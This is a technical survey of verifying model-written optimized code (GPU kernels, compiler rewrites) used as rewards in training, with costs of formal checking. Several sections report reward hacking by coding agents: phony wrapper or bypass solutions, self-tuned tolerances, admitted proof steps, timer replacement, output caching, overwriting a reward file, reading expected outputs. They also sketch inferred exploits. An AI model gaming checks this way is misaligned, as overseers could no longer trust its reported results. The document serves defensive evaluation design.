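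Compiler developers are also least likely to have tested unusual sequences. *Improving OpenCL Performance by Specializing Compiler Phase Selection and Ordering* (2018) reports that some custom orders crashed the compiler and that some of the resulting GPU kernels didn't finish, although a few of those may have needed more time. Cummins and colleagues removed one pass from their environment because it sorted parts of the program by memory address, which made its output vary from run to run. They also added tests to detect wrong output from programs that can be executed.

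*How to Train Your Little Dragon* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) restricts the choices in a similar way for GPU kernels. Its 8-billion-parameter model writes a script of edits, and TVM, a compiler for machine-learning programs, carries them out. One kind of edit splits a loop. For example, a loop with 216 iterations can become three nested loops with 54, 1 and 4 iterations, which cover the same 216 cases. The model supplies the 54 and the 1, and the software works out the 4, rejecting the edit if the numbers don't divide evenly.

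Edits of this kind rearrange a computation without replacing it, so the model can't express the ReLU shortcut. It also can't tamper with the timer or call PyTorch, because it never writes the code that runs. However, TVM's transformations come without proofs, and the reward still depends on comparing outputs on one random test case per task. A script that compiles but gives wrong results earns 0.35, while a correct one earns at least 1. After training with GRPO, 91.3% of the model's scripts for unoptimized kernels produced correct results on that test. Opus 5, the best general-purpose model in the comparison, reached 64.0%, but it had to write whole kernels in TVM's language.

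### Choosing among proved rules

Proved rewrite rules remove the need for such a test. For matrices A and B and a vector v, a rule might replace (AB)v with A(Bv). If A and B are 1,000 by 1,000, the first version takes about a billion multiplications and the second takes two million. Once someone has proved the rule for matrices of every size, a model can apply it anywhere without a further check. But the proof assumes exact real numbers, so the two versions can still round differently.

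Several systems follow this approach. *TensorRight* (2025) automates the proofs for rules that rewrite tensor graphs, which machine-learning compilers use to represent a network's computations. *RESOLVE* (Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues, 2026) mentions Exo, whose users build fast programs only from transformations already known to preserve meaning. *OptiGPU*, described in *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* (2026), starts from a program that already has a proof, and each of its transformations preserves that proof.

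Many useful rewrite rules are correct only under a condition. Replacing ReLU, max(x, 0), with x is correct if x is never negative. A compiler can prove this when x is the output of a sigmoid, which always lies between 0 and 1. In KernelBench's ReLU task, the test inputs happen to be positive, but nothing in the task guarantees this. A system that requires a proof of the condition would allow the rewrite after a sigmoid and reject it in the benchmark.

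The drawback is that the model can't make any improvement that the rules don't already contain. *Beyond the Phase Ordering Problem* (2024) describes a function with a redundant `if` that no order of LLVM's passes could remove. Two conditions in the function were equivalent, but to recognize this, LLVM would have had to move the variable `len` to the other side of one of them. For example, `a + len > b` and `a > b - len` are equivalent as long as nothing overflows. LLVM has no pass that makes this move, because addition and subtraction are equally fast, so the move alone doesn't make the code faster.

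The biggest loss from restricting the model is new algorithms. CUDA-L1 achieved a 64-fold speedup by using the fact that multiplying by a diagonal matrix only scales the rows of the other matrix. A restricted model could find this only if someone had already written a rule for diagonal matrices. Online softmax would likewise need rules for rescaling exponentials inside a loop. CompCert optimizes only moderately compared with gcc or clang, according to *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination*.

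### Writing the program together with its proof

A model can be left free to invent algorithms if it has to prove that they work. In 1997 Necula proposed *proof-carrying code*, in which the supplier of a program attaches a proof and the recipient only has to check it. The early proofs mostly covered memory safety. Martínez and Sorensen extend the idea to proofs about the full result of a GPU kernel.

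Kuiper is a language for GPU programs embedded in the proof language F\*. A thread can access a memory location only if it holds permission. Full permission allows writing, and only one thread can hold it at a time. Several threads can share partial permission, which allows reading. A kernel with a data race violates these rules, so it fails the check.

Suppose that a kernel multiplies matrices a and b, and each thread computes one entry of the result. Every thread gets partial permission for a and b and full permission for its own entry. The programmer states that this entry will end up as the correct sum of products, and supplies an invariant for the loop that computes it. Before round l, the running total is

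$$\text{sum} = \sum_{k=0}^{l-1} a_{\text{row},k}\, b_{k,\text{col}}$$

The verifier checks this invariant by induction, as in Necula's loop example. It also checks a proof that the threads' results together make up the whole matrix. Software then translates the Kuiper program into CUDA.

For sums that may be added in a different order, Kuiper uses a relation ≈ between a floating-point number and the real number it stands for:

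$$x \approx r \;\text{ and }\; y \approx s \quad\Rightarrow\quad x + y \approx r + s$$

In the last formula, the plus sign on the left is floating-point addition, which rounds, and the one on the right is exact addition. Under this rule, (f + g) + h and f + (g + h) both approximate the same real number, even if their bits differ. But the relation sets no limit on the rounding error. The matrix-vector kernel that KernelBench rejected for an error of 53.5 needed a more accurate summation method to pass, yet its specification stayed the same.

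### Kuiper and ProofWright on the same benchmark

In June 2026 Martínez and Sorensen reported verified Kuiper programs, written almost entirely by coding agents, for all 100 tasks in KernelBench's first level. They count 14 programs with exact specifications, which fix every bit of the output, and 86 with approximate ones based on ≈, although they label 22 as "exact" in their task-by-task list. Exact specifications suit simple operations such as ReLU, while matrix multiplication, convolution and softmax have approximate ones.

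The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7. For each task, an agent wrote a working kernel, ran KernelBench's tests, and then wrote the specification and the proof. When the proof failed, the verifier showed which step it couldn't confirm, and the agent revised its work. A person planned the larger pieces, helped with difficult kernels and reviewed the results.

Reusable parts made the work manageable. The kernel for mean squared error squares the differences between two lists, adds up the squares and divides the sum by the length of the lists. The first two steps are general building blocks with their own proofs. Once the agent had finished this kernel, three other error measures took only about 60 lines each.

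*ProofWright*, the earlier system that confirmed memory and thread safety for 74% of these tasks, proved full equivalence for only 14%, all of them kernels that process each number separately. For mean squared error, it could prove the part that squares the differences but not the part that adds them up, because that requires reasoning about how threads combine their results. Its safety proofs also sometimes failed for correct kernels. In 17% of tasks, the solver was unstable, so a small, irrelevant change could determine whether a proof succeeded.

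The comparison favours Kuiper for reasons besides the language. *ProofWright* had to verify CUDA kernels that a model had already written, while Kuiper's agents could choose whichever algorithm was easiest to prove. The agents also used newer models and had human help. Most of their kernels are less efficient than they could be, and Martínez and Sorensen say the kernels can't yet compete with hand-tuned CUDA. The language does allow fast kernels, since Kuiper's developers have written verified matrix multiplications that approach the speed of Nvidia's library. But *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* points out that optimized kernels tend to be long, and each extra loop needs more proof.

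The same thesis notes that Kuiper doesn't rule out deadlock. This gap matters little when the reward is for speed, since a kernel that hangs during timing gets no reward.

### How agents avoided the proof

The Kuiper agents were supposed to produce verified kernels, but early in the project they repeatedly submitted what Martínez and Sorensen call "phony" solutions. Some were Python wrappers that just called the original PyTorch operation. Others used the bridge, the small piece of unverified code that connects PyTorch to the Kuiper kernel. The agent put its own CUDA code there instead of passing the data to the verified kernel. Agents also wrote their own correctness checks and adjusted the tolerances until their answers passed.

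None of these solutions attacked the verifier. A wrapper has no proof to check, and if a bridge skips the verified kernel, the proof can be valid but apply to code that never runs. The harness therefore has to make sure the program it tests and times is the one the proof covers.

Martínez and Sorensen told the agents not to use these tricks and required every solution to use KernelBench's own test function. They also told the agents that the goal was to improve Kuiper, not just to solve the tasks. They checked by hand that the bridges contained no real computation. At times they ran a second, "skeptic" agent that looked for suspicious solutions and summarized them, but a person made the final decision. Policing the agents took up a noticeable share of the reviewers' time.

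### Unproved steps

Proof languages usually have a command for skipping a step. In F\*, `admit()` makes the verifier accept whatever remains to be proved. Programmers use it to postpone difficult parts, and the Kuiper agents could use it while getting a kernel to work. But if it stays in the finished program, the verifier can accept a kernel that returns zeros as a correct implementation of softmax.

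Martínez and Sorensen's defence is a text search for `admit` and similar commands. F\* can also list the assumptions in a program, which would be harder to evade, but the list currently includes many harmless ones. Browne and colleagues use the same stricter check as Trivet, in which Lean confirms that the finished proof depends only on Lean's standard axioms. This catches an assumption even if the agent hides it in a supporting lemma.

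Kuiper still has a few admitted steps, meaning steps assumed without proof. They concern which parts of the GPU can access which resources, and Martínez and Sorensen judged that proving them by hand would be tedious for little benefit. That seems reasonable for a research project whose authors chose the exceptions, but a model in training would gain from any exception it could use to avoid difficult work.

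### Specifications that are too weak or wrong

Even a complete proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose the specification for ReLU says that the output has the same length as the input and contains no negative numbers. A program that returns all zeros would satisfy it, as ReLU does. If the model writes its own specification, writing a weak one is the easiest way to get a fast program past the verifier.

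A precise specification can also be wrong. *ProofWright* gives an example for ReLU, which equals (x + |x|)/2. Its agent proved that this formula is correct, and a language model then translated it into a requirement for the CUDA kernel. The printed requirement omits the parentheses, giving x + |x|/2. At x = 2 this gives 3 instead of 2, and at x = -2 it gives -1 instead of 0. The kernel printed below it has the same mistake, so it satisfies the requirement. *ProofWright* reports that its authors checked the translations by hand, so the mistake may have arisen in preparing the paper. The example still shows how a wrong kernel could pass verification if the same model writes both the kernel and the requirement.

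Browne and colleagues avoid this by using ordinary software, not a language model, to translate both the PyTorch reference and the CUDA kernel into Lean. The software handles only a limited part of CUDA, but it always translates the same code the same way, and people can inspect the software for errors.

The conditions a proof places on the input are another weak point. A proof may assume that a kernel runs with exactly 256 threads per block, which is harmless if the harness always uses 256. But almost any kernel can be proved correct if the proof assumes that the array is empty. *ProofWright* prompts its agent for the least restrictive conditions it can find and checks that they can be satisfied, but it doesn't prove that they are the least restrictive.

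Human review is more practical for specifications than for kernels, because specifications are short and reusable. Matrix multiplication needs only one specification, no matter how many different kernels a model writes for it. Martínez and Sorensen told their agents to reuse existing specifications where possible and reviewed the new ones.

### Keeping the specification out of the candidate's reach

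Vedadi Gargary and colleagues, whose team includes both authors of the Kuiper study, have an agent write the specification from the reference program alone. The candidate can't influence it. They require a *tight* specification, which determines the output completely as some function F of the input, in exact arithmetic. If the reference program f and the candidate f′ both satisfy it, then

$$f(x) = F(x) = f'(x)$$

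for every valid input x, apart from rounding.

Some fast kernels use hardware features that Kuiper doesn't support. To check these too, an agent rewrites each kernel with as little parallelism as possible, and another step translates the simplified version into Kuiper. At both stages, the new version must reproduce the previous one's output bit for bit on a range of test inputs. Agents then prove that the Kuiper versions of the reference and the candidate satisfy the same specification.

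The team tried this on KernelBench candidates written by GPT-5.6 Sol, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Two were empty kernels that did no computation. Of the 14 candidates that completed the process, 11 received a proof, and the researchers confirmed by hand that all 11 specifications were tight. Two others used operations that Kuiper lacked. The last replaced the exponential in a sigmoid with a polynomial approximation. That kernel may be accurate enough in practice, but it can't be proved equivalent in exact arithmetic because it computes a different function.

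The method also worked on a kernel that combines several steps of a language model and runs up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. This kernel has a weaker guarantee than a program written in Kuiper would, because tests connect it to the simplified version that has the proof. If a candidate took a shortcut only on a rare input, the agent could leave the shortcut out of the simplified version, and the tests might never reveal the difference.

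The Kuiper study used coding agents without training them, so it doesn't show how a model would behave when rewarded for finding proofs. A training run could fix each task's specification in advance and have the model write only the kernel and its proof. The harness would reject unapproved assumptions, translate the verified program into CUDA itself, and time that version, so the agent would have no bridge code to write. People would then need to review only one specification per task, even if training produced thousands of candidate kernels for that task.

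## What formal checking costs during training

Fixing each task's specification in advance saves reviewers' time, but training still requires proof attempts on thousands of candidates. Whether that is practical depends mainly on how long one check takes, and measured times differ by a factor of more than 200,000.

### A budget for one training step

Suppose, as an illustration, that each training step uses 64 tasks and the model writes 16 candidates for each, which makes 1,024 programs. Suppose also that one check takes 125 seconds on one processor core, about what Volta needs for a large matrix multiplication. Then

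$$64 \times 16 \times 125\ \text{s} = 128{,}000\ \text{s} \approx 36\ \text{core-hours}$$

On 128 cores this takes 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. A run of 40 steps, the length of Kevin's, would spend 11 hours on checking. The machine also needs enough memory to run 128 checks at once, which is 128 gigabytes if each check uses 1 gigabyte and a terabyte if each uses 8.

Tests take much less time. If compiling and testing a candidate takes five seconds, all 1,024 take 40 seconds on the same cores, although GPU kernels also have to wait for a free GPU. If the tests reject 80% of the candidates, 205 remain, and formally checking them takes about 7 core-hours. The machine runs 128 of these checks at once and the other 77 afterwards, which takes 250 seconds. Testing and formal checking together then take just under five minutes per step, instead of 17 minutes.

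This saving shrinks as the model improves. By the end of training, SuperCoder passed its tests on 95% of programs. At that rate, the tests would remove only one candidate in 20, and the budget would return to about 17 minutes.

The 125 seconds are typical of one tool on one kind of kernel. Other checks cost far less or far more:

| Check | Average time | Time for 1,024 checks, one after another |
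|---|---|---|
| Alive2 on short functions (Singh and colleagues) | 2.46 milliseconds | 2.5 seconds |
| The illustration above | 125 seconds | 36 hours |
| Trivet on valid rewrites without loops (Liao and colleagues) | 684 seconds | 195 hours |

The first figure may overstate Alive2's speed, since it probably includes attempts that Alive2 rejected at once for syntax errors. Using Trivet also means paying for its language model. At about $1.50 per proof, a training step with 1,024 proofs would cost about $1,500, and 40 such steps about $60,000. For now, proofs of this kind make sense only for candidates that a cheaper checker can't prove or refute.

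### Ordering the checks

A harness can run its checks from the cheapest to the most expensive and stop at the first failure. It compiles the candidate, tests it, searches for a counterexample, and attempts a proof only if the search finds nothing. If c is the cost of a stage and s the share of candidates that survive it, the average cost per candidate that compiles is

$$c_{\text{test}} + s_{\text{test}}\,(c_{\text{search}} + s_{\text{search}}\,c_{\text{proof}})$$

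If the tests take five seconds and pass 20% of candidates, the search takes ten seconds and passes three quarters of those, and the proof takes 125 seconds, then checking a candidate takes an average of 5 + 0.2 × (10 + 0.75 × 125), or about 26 seconds. The search saves time on average as long as it rejects more than 8% of the candidates that reach it.

Alive2 doesn't need separate runs for the last two stages, because a single solver query can return either a proof or a counterexample. The order matters more when a language model writes the proof. A wrong program has no proof, so the attempt can continue until time runs out, which took two hours in the Trivet experiments. Trivet refuted invalid rewrites without loops in only 61 seconds on average, at a cost of about 8 cents each. A failed search is slower, taking about five minutes in the one case Liao and colleagues report.

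By these figures, searching first saves time when more than about 4% of the candidates are wrong. In the final LLM-VeriOpt model, 5.4% of answers were wrong. Trivet itself starts both attempts at once, which shortens the wait but uses computation on an attempt it then abandons.

Because the equivalence proof still comes last, an early stage can't let a hack through, but it can reject a correct program, as KernelBench's tolerance did with the matrix-vector kernel.

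### Skipping and shortening checks

Some checks are unnecessary. Alive2 skips any function that an optimization left unchanged. In the five applications on which Lopes, Lee and colleagues (2021) tried it, skipping these functions removed more than 99% of about 6.5 million function pairs. A training run would save less, because most candidates differ from the reference program. But a model often writes the same candidate twice, and the harness can then reuse the first verdict.

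Such a cache doesn't weaken the check if each entry records everything the proof depends on, including the input sizes and the checker's settings. If an entry records only the program's text, a kernel proved for 4,096 columns would also pass at 4,095. The cache also shouldn't store a failed proof attempt as a permanent failure, because a later attempt may succeed. Ye and colleagues had an agent write faster Lean functions with proofs, and on 54 functions the first attempt brought no improvement. A fresh attempt succeeded on 21 of them. Their agents could also reuse parts of proofs. In Gron, a JSON tool, the agent proved lemmas about character types for one rewrite and used them again in the proof for a later one.

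Shorter time limits make little difference on ordinary code. When Lopes and colleagues raised the limit from one minute to five, they got a few extra proofs, with a roughly proportional increase in running time. The number of refuted pairs rose by less than 17%, and these extra refutations wouldn't change a reward that gives zero for both wrong and inconclusive answers. Shorter limits matter more for hard arithmetic, because proofs can take much longer. Alive2 proved five of the Trivet study's difficult valid rewrites, taking a median of 941 seconds, so a one-minute limit would have lost most of them. A limit in seconds also makes the reward depend on how busy the machine is, which a limit on the solver's steps would avoid.

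A harness can also skip proofs that can't affect the reward. In LLM-VeriOpt's speed stage, a candidate that is no faster than the original gets no reward even if it is correct, so a harness can estimate speed first and skip the proof for those candidates.

Checking only the fastest candidates is riskier, because GRPO reinforces whatever scores above the group's average. Suppose four candidates pass the tests with speedups of 10, 2, 1.5 and 1, an average of 3.6. The harness checks only the first and refutes it, so its reward drops to 0 and the average to 1.1. The second and third candidates are now above the average, and GRPO would reinforce them unchecked. To be safe, the harness has to check candidates from fastest to slowest until it has checked every one above the current average. This saves many checks when the fastest candidates are correct and very few when many of them are hacks. Slow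 incorrect programs may still keep their rewards, which raises the average and makes the correct programs score slightly worse relative to it.

Checking a random tenth of the candidates would be simpler, but the model would still be rewarded for the ReLU shortcut's 374-fold speedup nine times out of ten.

Checks also get faster if the checker uses a simpler model of the machine. Lee, Kim and Hur, in *An SMT Encoding of LLVM’s Memory Model*, sped up Alive2 partly by assuming that the address of any memory a function allocates for itself begins with the bit 1, and every other address with 0. They considered this reasonable because a compiler isn't malicious and won't exploit the assumption. But training a model to write fast code would reinforce an exploit it stumbled on, even if the model wasn't malicious.

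In ordinary programs on most 64-bit systems, the first bit of a local variable's address is 0. A candidate could check that bit, do the full computation if it is 1, and take a shortcut if it is 0. Under the assumption, a proof would cover only the full computation, while the real machine would always take the shortcut. If the shortcut also passed the tests, as the one for ReLU did, the candidate would get its reward. This exploit is inferred from the memory model's design, not a reported case.

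### How often Alive2 has no answer

More than half of the function pairs in the application trial used features that Alive2 didn't support. The rest show how the solver copes with realistic code when nothing is missing from the tool. Here "undecided" means that the solver ran out of time or memory:

| Program | Pairs proved, refuted or undecided | Share undecided |
|---|---|---|
| bzip2 | 1,078 | 68% |
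| gzip | 1,853 | 52% |
| oggenc | 1,104 | 60% |
| ph7 | 2,793 | 49% |
| SQLite | 4,554 | 48% |
| All five | 11,382 | 52% |

Lee and colleagues repeated the trial on the same programs, using only pairs of functions with memory operations and unrolling each loop once. About 54% of these pairs were undecided. In both trials, the functions in a pair usually differed by one optimization pass or a short series of passes, so a language model's larger rewrites would probably be harder to decide.

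The undecided pairs also used most of the computing time. In the first trial, 5,472 checks timed out after at least a minute each, which adds up to at least 91 hours. The whole trial took about 14 hours on eight cores, or 113 core-hours. If each core ran one check at a time, about 80% of the computation went into checks that timed out.

In training, these failures would probably cluster by task. If the reference program contains a division that the solver can't handle, the solver will fail on nearly every candidate for that task too. When all 16 candidates score zero, the group gives GRPO no learning signal, and the compute used to generate, test and check them is wasted.

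AI-assisted proofs can settle far more cases, at least when the two programs have a similar structure. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compares its tool, R2C2, with two older ones on 519 translations from C to Rust. VERT, which combines random tests with a bounded check, gave no result on 229, and RustAssure, which explores a limited number of paths through each program, gave none on 298. R2C2 proved 486 correct, found counterexamples for 26 and left seven unsettled.

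R2C2 also proved 120 translations correct for which VERT had reported a difference, and refuted five that VERT had accepted. If VERT's verdicts were used as a reward, the first kind of mistake would penalize correct programs and the second would reward incorrect ones. These results may not carry over to code optimization, because an optimization may replace the original algorithm, while a translation usually keeps it.

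### The pull toward easily proved rewrites

Giving unproved rewrites no reward pushes a model toward ones that are easy to prove, but it is hard to say how strong this effect is in practice. Singh and colleagues think they see it in their model, which learned to imitate the Wyvern optimizer and had Alive2 check its output. The model never transformed more functions in a program than Wyvern. On about 76% of the benchmarks it transformed fewer and produced slower code, and its average running time was nearly twice Wyvern's.

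Singh and colleagues attribute this caution partly to verification, but the evidence is weak. The model received no feedback from Alive2 during training, and only 19 programs failed their first check, mostly because of syntax errors. Wyvern had transformed only 615 of the 2,307 training functions, so the model may have learned to leave most functions alone. They acknowledge that imitating Wyvern encourages conservative behaviour.

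Ye and colleagues propose a better experiment, which is to run the same agent with and without the proof requirement and compare the changes it attempts. Their existing results show that a change with an easy proof can still produce a large speedup. The agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, produced faster versions of 156 of 189 small Lean functions and proved each equal to the original. In one case it kept every step of the algorithm but stored the numbers in an array instead of a list. The new version ran 125 times as fast, and the proof only had to show that the array and the list held the same values.

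Other large speedups needed harder proofs. One reference program finds the length of the longest increasing subsequence, the most numbers one can pick from a list, in order, so that each is larger than the last. It tries up to 2ⁿ selections from a list of n numbers. The agent's version fills in a table in about n² steps. It ran more than 4,000 times as fast, but its proof needed a lemma connecting every table lookup to the original recursion. With a short time limit, the agent might be rewarded for the array but not for the table. The median speedup over all 189 functions was only 1.12. Without the comparison run, nobody can tell how much of that is due to the proof requirement.

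An agent can also make a proof easier by proving less. Suppose a fast program g agrees with the reference f whenever some condition P holds. Ye and colleagues point out that the combined program

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} g(x) & \text{if } P(x) \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

is then equal to f on every input, at the cost of evaluating P on each call. This could even make a bounded proof safe. If Alive2 has checked a loop for up to eight iterations, h can use the new code for arrays of up to eight elements and the old code for longer ones. Unfortunately, short arrays are where speed matters least.

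*Compiler-Runtime Co-operative Chain of Verification for LLM-Based Code Optimization* (2026) also divides verification between the compiler and the running program. It is meant to help compilers use more of the rewrites that language models suggest, since symbolic checkers cover too few of them.

### Invariants from language models

Many proofs about loops fail because the solver can't find a suitable invariant. *Quokka* (2025) presents a system that uses a language model to suggest one. For example, a program might start with x = 10 and add 7 until x reaches some limit, and the goal might be to prove that x doesn't end up as 700. The invariant that x is positive is correct but doesn't help. A better one is that x always leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, because 700 leaves a remainder of 0.

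Quokka uses a conventional verifier to check in parallel whether a suggested invariant is correct and whether the goal follows from it. As with Trivet, a bad suggestion can only waste time.

*Language Models for Program Reasoning and Optimization* (Wei, 2026) reports results for the verifier UAutomizer on 866 problems. GPT-5.2 suggested a correct invariant for 710 of them, but the verifier finished at least 1.2 times as fast on only 81 problems, and at least twice as fast on 51. Most of the failures that Wei classified were timeouts rather than wrong invariants, so the model often suggested invariants that were as hard to prove as the original goal.

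The training data may be part of the trouble. Pinto, Elboher and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Invariants Are Equal*, found that training on UAutomizer's own invariants helped little and sometimes did harm. One of their examples starts with x = 0 and y = 100, and each iteration adds 3 to x and subtracts 5 from y. UAutomizer described this loop with a list of 21 alternatives, though one equation is enough:

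$$5x + 3y = 300$$

Each iteration adds 15 to the first term and subtracts 15 from the second. Pinto and colleagues had a language model shorten such invariants and kept only the versions that the verifier could confirm and use. They then tested the trained models on 123 hard problems. A 4-billion-parameter model sped up 24.7% of them, compared with 11.1% before training. Where it helped, the average speedup was about 12-fold. The average time over all 123 problems fell from 193 seconds to 166. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 163 seconds, level with GPT-5.2. It solved two to four of the 20 problems on which UAutomizer had timed out.

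These figures measure waiting time, but total computation matters more when a training run has a thousand checks in the queue. Quokka uses two cores per problem, so a check that finishes 1.2 times as fast may need up to 1.67 times as much computation. A check must finish at least twice as fast to be certain of using no more computation, and just 6% of Wei's problems reached that speedup. Pinto and colleagues assume a third process in their averages, because the original verifier keeps running alongside. For training, it therefore seems best to save learned invariants for checks that have already timed out.

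Both studies prove a statement about a single program. A harness can express equivalence as such a statement by running the reference program, then the candidate, and asserting that their results match. However, the invariants then have to describe the loops in both programs.

### The cost of building the tools

A verified compiler needs no new proof for each program, but someone has to build it and prove it correct first. Leroy estimated that CompCert took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq, about three quarters of them for the correctness proof. Coding agents may reduce this work. Ye and colleagues point to verified software that agents have already built in Lean, including a compiler.

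CompCert also produces slower code than gcc does with optimization turned on. In Leroy's measurements, its code was about 7% slower than gcc's at -O1 and 12% slower at -O2, though more than twice as fast as gcc's unoptimized code. A model's rewrite therefore has to run about 1.12 times as fast as the original to make up for switching from gcc -O2 to CompCert. If the harness compiles both the reference program and the candidate with CompCert, much of the slowdown cancels out of the reward, but the model may then earn reward for improvements that gcc would have made by itself.

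Validating an ordinary compiler's output avoids that penalty. Sewell, Myreen and Klein (2013), in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel*, did this for seL4, an operating-system kernel of about 9,500 lines of C whose source code already had a correctness proof. They compared the source with the machine code from an unmodified gcc, using SMT solvers to automate nearly all of the work. At gcc's first optimization level, they covered every function in the earlier proof, which left out assembly routines and direct access to hardware. At the second level, they covered most of the kernel.

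## Which ways of gaming the reward remain after a proof

Even if checking took no time or compute and the checker always reached a verdict, a candidate could still earn undeserved reward, because a proof of equivalence covers only the candidate's results. The table matches the documented kinds of hack with five kinds of check. D marks entries that someone has demonstrated on real programs, and I marks entries inferred from what a checker's designers say it models.

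| Hack | Tests on varied inputs | Proof over the real numbers | Proof of exact floating-point equality | Screening of the code | Protected timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut for particular inputs | Catch some (D) | Rejects (I) | Rejects (I) | Catches some (D) | Misses, unless the time is impossibly short (I) |
| Lower precision | Catch some (D) | Accepts (I) | Rejects (I) | Catches some (D) | Misses (I) |
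| Altered timing | Miss (D) | Accepts (I) | Accepts (I) | Catches some (D) | Catches known methods (D) |
| Cached outputs | Catch some (D) | Depends on the cache (I) | Depends on the cache (I) | Catches some (D) | Catches, if the inputs change (D) |
| Call to the original library | Miss (D) | Accepts or gives no verdict (I) | Accepts or gives no verdict (I) | Catches most (D) | Misses (I) |

The proof columns are all inferences because researchers have mostly evaluated their checkers on kernels that nobody wrote to game a reward.

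Of the 589 submissions that Lin and colleagues flagged at Nvidia, 493 (84%) lowered the precision, replaced the functions that report elapsed time, or hid work on another stream. An equivalence proof over the real numbers would not rule out any of these. The tally leaves out wrong kernels that the tests rejected or that nobody noticed, so proofs could prevent more than the remaining 16% of hacking.

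### Why a proof can't vouch for the clock

An equivalence proof treats a program as a function from inputs to outputs. Those outputs can't include running time, because every faster program would then count as different from the reference program.

The harness measures the running time, and a candidate that runs in the same process can often interfere with the measurement. Suppose a correct kernel takes 2 milliseconds, the same as the reference program, but the candidate's file also replaces the timer's read-out function with one that always returns 0.01 milliseconds. The proof about the kernel is still valid, but the harness records a 200-fold speedup.

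Caching outputs can be a subtler version of the same problem. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) presents a benchmark of long programming tasks, including 18 in which an agent must speed up functions in real software libraries. The researchers attacked their own graders before releasing them. In one attack on BoringSSL, a cryptography library, they made an encryption function store its results and return them for repeated inputs. The harness measured a 194-fold speedup, compared with 38-fold for the honest reference solution.

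A cache that compares the whole input always returns the right answer, so the function is still equivalent to the original. The caches in CUDA-L1's training looked up only the memory address, which is why they could be wrong. A candidate could even carry an answer in its source code. If the harness always times the input t, the model can store f(t) as a constant and write

$$h(x) = \begin{cases} \text{the stored value of } f(t) & \text{if } x = t \\ f(x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

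This program equals f on every input, so a sound checker could correctly accept it. It is faster on the one timed input, t, whenever comparing x with t takes less time than computing f(t). This exploit is inferred, not reported. Zeng and colleagues block the cache by changing the inputs on every timed call, which would also defeat a stored constant.

Fresh inputs don't help if they all share a property that makes the work easy, as they do for GPT-5.5's running-product kernel. Timing that kernel on larger numbers as well would expose the problem.

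### Putting the timer out of reach

Lin and colleagues run each candidate in its own process, so that it can't affect later candidates, and prepare the reference outputs and times separately. A candidate can still tamper with a timer that runs inside its process, so the harness checks the memory addresses of the timing functions before and after each run to detect whether the candidate has replaced them.

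The harness also counts threads to find background work, forbids extra streams, and waits for outstanding GPU work. It accepts only ordinary PyTorch tensors as outputs, which rules out placeholders that compute their values after timing ends. Before every timed run, it copies the inputs to new addresses and clears the GPU's cache by overwriting 256 megabytes. But the copies hold the same values, so a cache that compares input values could still work. To catch such caches, Lin and colleagues rely on a language model that reads the code.

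Some of these rules also restrict candidates that don't game the reward. A kernel can't use several streams even where that would make it faster, although Lin and colleagues expect the loss of speed to be small for the large kernels in language models.

Zeng and colleagues go further and treat the agent's code as hostile. They copy the agent's work into a separate container, rebuild the program from source, and run it as a user who cannot read the expected outputs or write the reward. Before computing the score, they also stop any process the agent has left running. Some of these rules block attacks that had worked on early versions of the graders. In one, a background process overwrote the reward file with a 1. In another, a program found the expected outputs on disk and passed 62 of 133 cases. A proof would not have stopped the first attack, because it changes the score after every check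 has finished.

### Timing the program that has the proof

An agent could also write one version of a function for the timer and another for actual use. Zeng and colleagues build the timing program themselves and confirm that the function they time is the one the library calls. A reward based on proofs likewise requires that the timed program be the proved one. The Kuiper agents violated this requirement when they sent the data to their own code instead of the verified kernel.

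For GPU kernels, the harness could compile each candidate once to PTX, the low-level code that Volta reads, then use the same file for both the equivalence check and timing. The candidate would have no code of its own on the main processor, so it couldn't open streams, replace the clock or call PyTorch. This setup would be less flexible, because some legitimate candidates combine several kernels or choose their settings at run time. The harness would also have to use the input sizes and thread counts that the proof assumes.

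### Times that no chip could reach

A fake time is sometimes too good to be true. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest possible running time for each task from its arithmetic operations and the data it has to move:

$$T_{\text{limit}} = \max\left(\frac{\text{operations}}{\text{operations per second}},\; \frac{\text{bytes moved}}{\text{bytes per second}}\right)$$

KernelBench's ReLU task processes about 1.6 billion four-byte numbers. Reading them and writing the results moves 12.9 gigabytes. The GPU in Nvidia's tests can move 8 terabytes per second, so the task takes at least 1.6 milliseconds. A candidate that returns the input untouched finishes far sooner, so its runtime would reveal the cheating even if every output matched.

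Lin and colleagues treat a time below the limit as a reason for an audit, not as proof of cheating. They derive the limit from the reference program's operations and array sizes, so it doesn't account for better algorithms that exploit the values in those arrays. For example, CUDA-L1's 64-fold speedup for diagonal matrices was legitimate, but a limit based on the full matrix multiplication would probably have flagged it.

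Smaller false speedups can also stay under the limit. Lin and colleagues point out that a kernel can be ten times as fast as PyTorch and still more than ten times slower than the hardware allows. On a task like that, another tenfold speedup could be false and go undetected.

The benchmark scores a candidate's time T against the time of an already optimized baseline:

$$S = \frac{T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}}}{(T - T_{\text{limit}}) + (T_{\text{baseline}} - T_{\text{limit}})}$$

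A candidate that matches the baseline scores 0.5, and one that reaches the limit scores 1. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the baseline takes 100, a candidate that takes 75 scores 0.67. But the formula is only meant for times at or above the limit, so a candidate that fakes a time of 10 microseconds scores 5. A training run that used this score would have to give such candidates no reward until someone had examined them.

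### When the reference program is at fault

In three KernelBench tasks, the reference program always returns zeros, so a kernel that only writes zeros is equivalent to it and even a better checker would accept it. Long chains of operations can reduce to zero by accident. For example, taking the smaller of x and 0 and then forcing the result into the range from 0 to 1 always gives 0.

Nvidia's harness rejects an all-zero output only when the reference program's output is not all zero. Zhang and colleagues dropped three tasks from their benchmark because they were the only ones of the 250 whose reference output stayed constant on all four versions of the test inputs.

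An equivalence checker could find many such tasks before training starts by trying to prove that each reference program always returns a constant, such as zero, or returns its own input. Any task where a proof succeeds needs repair or removal. This takes a few checks per task, while training takes one for every candidate. These checks wouldn't find a reference program that is merely slow or that wastes work in a less obvious way.

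Zeros also pass KernelBench's test on the softmax task, but no sound checker would accept a kernel that writes them, because the correct outputs, though tiny, are not zero.

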